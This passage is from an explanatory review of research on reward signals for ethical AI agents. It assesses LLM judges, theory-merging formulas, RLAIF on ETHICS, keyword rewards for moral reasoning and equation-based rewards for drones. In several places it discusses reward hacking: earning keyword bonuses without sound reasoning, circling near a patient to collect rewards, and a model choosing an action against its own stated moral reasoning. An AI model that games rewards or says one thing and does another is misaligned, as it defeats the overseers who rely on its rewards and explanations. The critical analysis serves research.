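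The same system awards 2.5 points for a maths answer that a program has checked against the known solution. The two rewards are equal, although one rests on an independent check and the other on the model's confidence in its own answer. If the model misunderstands a criterion, it can make the same mistake when answering and when judging the answer. The judgement consists only of probabilities, with no stated reasons to examine.

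### Merging several ethical theories

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) tried to avoid depending on one moral view in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to reason in turn as a consequentialist, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and an advocate of social justice. Each time, the model divided a total belief of 1 among the available actions according to how good it judged them to be. A formula then merged the five sets of beliefs into one reward for each action.

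The formula comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors. Suppose a driving agent can change lanes to rescue someone or stay in its lane. Four theories put 0.6 on changing lanes and 0.4 on staying, while the fifth strongly objects, with 0.1 and 0.9. The merging works as follows:

1. Measure how far apart each pair of theories is, using H(average of the two) − ½H(one) − ½H(other), where H is entropy. Theories with identical beliefs are at distance 0.
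2. Give each theory a *credibility* inversely proportional to its average distance from the others. Each of the four gets 0.235 and the objector gets 0.059.
3. Multiply the credibility by e to the power of the theory's own entropy, which favours uncertain theories. This factor is 1.96 for the four and 1.38 for the objector.
4. Rescale the results to add up to 1. Each of the four now has a weight of 0.239, and the objector has 0.042.
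5. Take the weighted average of the beliefs, which is 0.58 for changing lanes and 0.42 for staying.
6. Combine this average with itself four times by *Dempster's rule*, a way of pooling evidence from independent sources. Here that means raising both numbers to the fifth power and rescaling them, which gives 0.83 and 0.17.

A plain average of the five theories would have been 0.50 for each action. The formula turned that tie into a strong preference, partly because it gave almost no weight to the opposing theory and partly because it counted one average as five independent pieces of evidence.

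Discounting outliers makes sense for sensors, because an outlying reading probably comes from a faulty device. But when an action is wrong under only one moral theory, that theory may be the only one that accounts for a violation of someone's rights. The formula also gives the opinion based on that theory less weight for being confident. Since all five opinions come from GPT-4o-mini, a misunderstanding of the scene could affect all of them, and their agreement would then look like strong evidence.

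The rewards for the available actions always add up to 1, so they only rank the actions. If every option is terrible, the least bad one still earns a positive reward.

Dubey and colleagues tested the system in two simple simulations. In one, a robot had to fetch milk, ideally while soothing the five crying babies in the room and not waking the six sleeping ones. The merged reward worked better than simulated human feedback, but a hand-written reward worked best. In the other, a car had to avoid collisions while rescuing elderly people trapped in traffic. It rescued more people with the merged reward than with simulated human feedback. It rescued still more with a hand-written reward, but with that reward it also collided and changed lanes excessively.

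The "human" feedback came from a program that followed ethical rules, and the researchers left comparisons with real people to future work. The milk task produced a clear mismatch between reason and reward. GPT-4o-mini sometimes recognised that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it would go against its moral aims, but still chose to go right because the milk was that way. Anyone who read only the explanation before that choice would have approved of it. Another route would have brought GPT-4o-mini closer to the milk without waking the baby.

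Merging also hides which theory counted against an action. As Knoks and Slavkovik point out, a single moral reward signal allows for only one respect in which an action can be good. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system that preserves more of the reasoning by using a separate judge for each moral value. Each judge calculates a reward from explicit arguments for and against the action. The agent still receives one combined number, but a person could trace it back to the arguments.

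### Learning from a model's preferences

Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that learns to score answers from pairs in which one answer is marked as preferred. Originally people chose the preferred answer, but a language model can also do this.

*Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with direct scoring on the five parts of ETHICS. In the first method, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the better of two written justifications for a verdict, and a small reward model learned from its choices. In direct scoring, the open model GPT-OSS supplied the rewards. The table shows how often Flan-T5-XL, the model trained on these rewards, matched the human labels.

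| Part of ETHICS | Untrained (%) | Fine-tuned on labels (%) | Trained reward model (%) | Direct scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenarios | 52.0 | 62.7 | 52.3 | 51.3 |
| Virtue | 55.5 | 78.6 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3 | 96.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 |
| Duties and excuses | 51.2 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Justice | 57.9 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 57.0 |

Neither kind of reward improved much on the untrained model. Fine-tuning on labels did much better on most parts, although the researchers think the order of the answers in the data inflated the 96.9% figure.

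Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues attribute the failure to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to earn high rewards without doing the task well. Their results make this unlikely for the trained reward models. In comparisons, those models rated the fine-tuned version's answers above those of the version trained on their rewards in 51% to 85% of cases, depending on the part of ETHICS. A version that had exploited the rewards should have scored higher. The training seems to have failed even as measured by the rewards it was meant to increase, so the experiment can't show which source of rewards is better.

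The reward models' accuracy is also weak evidence that they can recognise a good justification. In the test pairs, Gemini's justification was always labelled better than Llama 2's, so a reward model could do well by recognising Gemini's style. For justice, the reward model preferred the justification labelled worse in 93.75% of pairs. The researchers reported this figure as its accuracy because the justifications labelled worse turned out to be more detailed. But a reward model that favours detail can give a high score to a long, mistaken argument. The final verdicts were checked against human labels, but nobody compared Gemini's preferences between justifications with people's.

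Rewards can diverge from people's judgements even when people supply the preferences. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a reward model trained on human choices between chatbot answers. They define *alignment resistance* as the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the rejected answer at least as high a score as the one people chose:

1 − (number of pairs where the chosen answer scores higher) / (number of all pairs).

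Resistance was 26% of 160,800 pairs. The abstract links this figure to data on which a language model disagreed with people, but the calculation covers every pair. An earlier version of the reward model, before training on these choices, had a resistance of 43%, so the training helped. However, it also moved 8% of pairs from agreement with people to disagreement.

In an audit, GPT-4 Turbo labelled each answer as helpful or not and harmless or not, and the researchers inferred from these labels which answer it would prefer. Where the reward model had agreed with people both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people 86% of the time. Where the reward model had disagreed with people both times, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them only 34% of the time. These rates apparently exclude the 73% of pairs for which GPT-4 Turbo's labels showed no preference.

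One explanation is that many of the human choices in the disputed pairs were careless or arbitrary. In support of this, Revel and colleagues checked by hand and found that the two answers were often indistinguishable. Another explanation is that the two models make the same mistakes about what is helpful or harmless. Either way, alignment resistance isn't an error rate, and a developer shouldn't treat a second model's agreement with a reward as independent confirmation.

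The reward model's scores also depended partly on style. Other things being equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, and eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than plain text. When another model rewrote a sample of the answers in a different tone, agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%.

### Rewarding the reasoning

If a reward depends only on an agent's choice, the agent can learn to make the right choice for a bad reason. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) therefore rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for both its choice and its reasoning. They used ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice and trained separate versions of the model to follow utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics.

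A choice earns 3 points if it fits the theory and loses 1 if it doesn't, while an unclear answer loses 3. Each keyword associated with the theory adds 0.3, up to 2 points, so seven keywords are enough for the full bonus.

| Choice | No keywords | Seven or more keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the theory | 3 | 5 |
| Does not fit the theory | −1 | 1 |
| Unclear | −3 | −1 |

An and Du write that the cap prevents the bonus from outweighing the penalties, but a wrong choice with enough keywords still earns 1 point, though it never earns more than a right choice. However, the training method compares four answers to the same scenario and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all four make the same choice, only the keywords determine which ones it reinforces. If "duty" is on the keyword list, an argument that mentions duty only to dismiss it could earn the same bonus as one that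 applies it. An and Du acknowledge that keywords may miss moral nuance and suggest replacing them with learned evaluators.

The training changed the model's choices in 50 new scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and for deontology from 0.207 to 0.657. Virtue ethics started at 0.586 and did not improve. The formula exaggerates differences between the theories, so the scores can't be read as shares of choices. The improved scores are the best reached at any point in training, and the deontological version got worse after its peak.

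The bigger problem is that Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the choices that counted as utilitarian, deontological or virtuous in both training and testing, although people had vetted the original scenarios. For example, it labeled killing a wounded enemy who might soon fight again as the utilitarian choice. Many utilitarians would disagree, since a practice of killing the wounded could cause far more suffering. A model that learned Claude's mistakes would score well on the test, which didn't measure whether the model's reasons were sound.

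A language model can grade the reasoning without keywords, but its grades need checking too. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored agents' moral reasoning from 0 to 4 in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The researchers acknowledge that they had not validated its scores against human moral judgements.

Rewards from a grader that agrees with people about good arguments may still not improve a model's moral judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, argue moral dilemmas and then judge its own arguments in pairs. Its ratings of argument quality resembled those of human annotators. Rewarding the winning arguments made the model more decisive, but the paper concludes that training can increase consistency without improving moral judgement.

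Some researchers who train general-purpose reward models use stricter formulas. In *R-Align* (2026), a judgement earns 1 point if its verdict is correct and another model approves its analysis, and 0 otherwise. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies a reward for the correct verdict by a score for how well the listed reasons match human ones. Good reasons therefore can't compensate for a wrong verdict, whereas keywords partly can in *MoralReason*. The score for reasons is higher when the matching ones appear earlier in the list. If people gave two reasons and a model lists them first and third, the standard formula for this score gives (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If it lists them second and third, the score is 0.58.

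These formulas require trustworthy reasons for comparison. For moral cases, *MoReBench* (2025) provides 23,018 criteria that experts wrote for judging reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. The method in *Judging the Justification* (2026) takes less work because it checks whether a rationale is valid and supports its verdict without using a reference explanation. This check could catch contradictions but would probably miss a coherent argument from a false moral premise.

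### Turning reasons into rules

Reasons can also guide an agent without becoming part of its reward. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that learns rules of the form "if this fact holds, do that". The rules remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses. In the paper's example, the agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It may meet someone on the bridge and could push them into the water, and it may see someone drowning.

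Suppose the agent has learned to wait when someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but doesn't know which rule takes priority. If both situations occur at once and it can't follow both rules, it picks one at random. If it waits, a *moral judge* tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent then ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule. If it had no rescue rule, it would add one.

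In this design, a wrong reason can cause mistakes later even when the verdict is correct. If the judge's reason for requiring a rescue was that someone was on the bridge, the verdict would still be right for that case, but an agent with no other rescue rule would later ignore a drowning person when the bridge was empty. A person could find the mistake by reading the rules, but not by looking at the reward, which would be 1 for the rescue with either reason.

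Dargasz (2025) built the first working version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent learned its duties from feedback and followed them in simulated bridge worlds. The judge giving the feedback was a program with fixed rules, so the experiments show that the agent can learn reasons from consistent feedback. They don't show that those reasons would satisfy people. Real judges might contradict one another, a problem Baum and colleagues leave to later work. A language model could serve as the judge, but neither study tested one. Someone must also specify which facts are morally relevant, which is much easier in the bridge worlds than in real life.

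### Deriving rewards from mathematical models

In *ME*, Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) replace most hand-set values with equations from the field in which the agent will work, to ground rewards in something other than language models or programmers' intuitions. In one simulation, a drone carries a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest. The reward depends on a published estimate of the chance of survival, 0.549 × t^−0.584, where t is the number of minutes until defibrillation. Survival falls from 55% at one minute to 37% at two, but only from 15% at nine minutes to 14% at ten. A programmer who deducts one point per step would treat both one-minute delays as equally bad. The researchers subtract the highest possible survival rate from each value, so that the drone can't collect rewards by circling near the patient.

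In another simulation, a drone crosses a game reserve, and equations for predator and prey populations estimate how much it disturbs the ecosystem. In the third, a drone delivers aid after a disaster, and the reward depends on predicted deaths, people affected and financial damage. For each task, the researchers compared the equations with five hand-set reward functions in five simulated areas:

- In the reserve, the equations led to routes that disturbed no wildlife in any area, while the hand-set rewards caused significantly more disturbance.
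- In the medical task, the equations did better than the average hand-set reward and as well as the best.
- In the disaster task, they relieved more total damage than the average hand-set reward in four of the five areas, though some hand-set rewards did better still.

The equations were therefore more dependable than one programmer's guesses, which varied widely in quality. But the researchers measured success largely with the same equations that supplied the rewards, so an error in an equation would have raised both the reward and the apparent success. They didn't ask people whether the chosen routes were ethical.

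Choosing the equations still requires moral judgement. To estimate an area's need for aid, Rigley and colleagues multiply predicted deaths by people affected and by financial damage. If two areas have the same predicted deaths and number of people affected, but one has twice the predicted financial damage, that area counts as needing twice as much help. Many people would reject that, because it favours places with more expensive property. But they could find the assumption in the formula and change it, which they could not do with a bare score from a language model.
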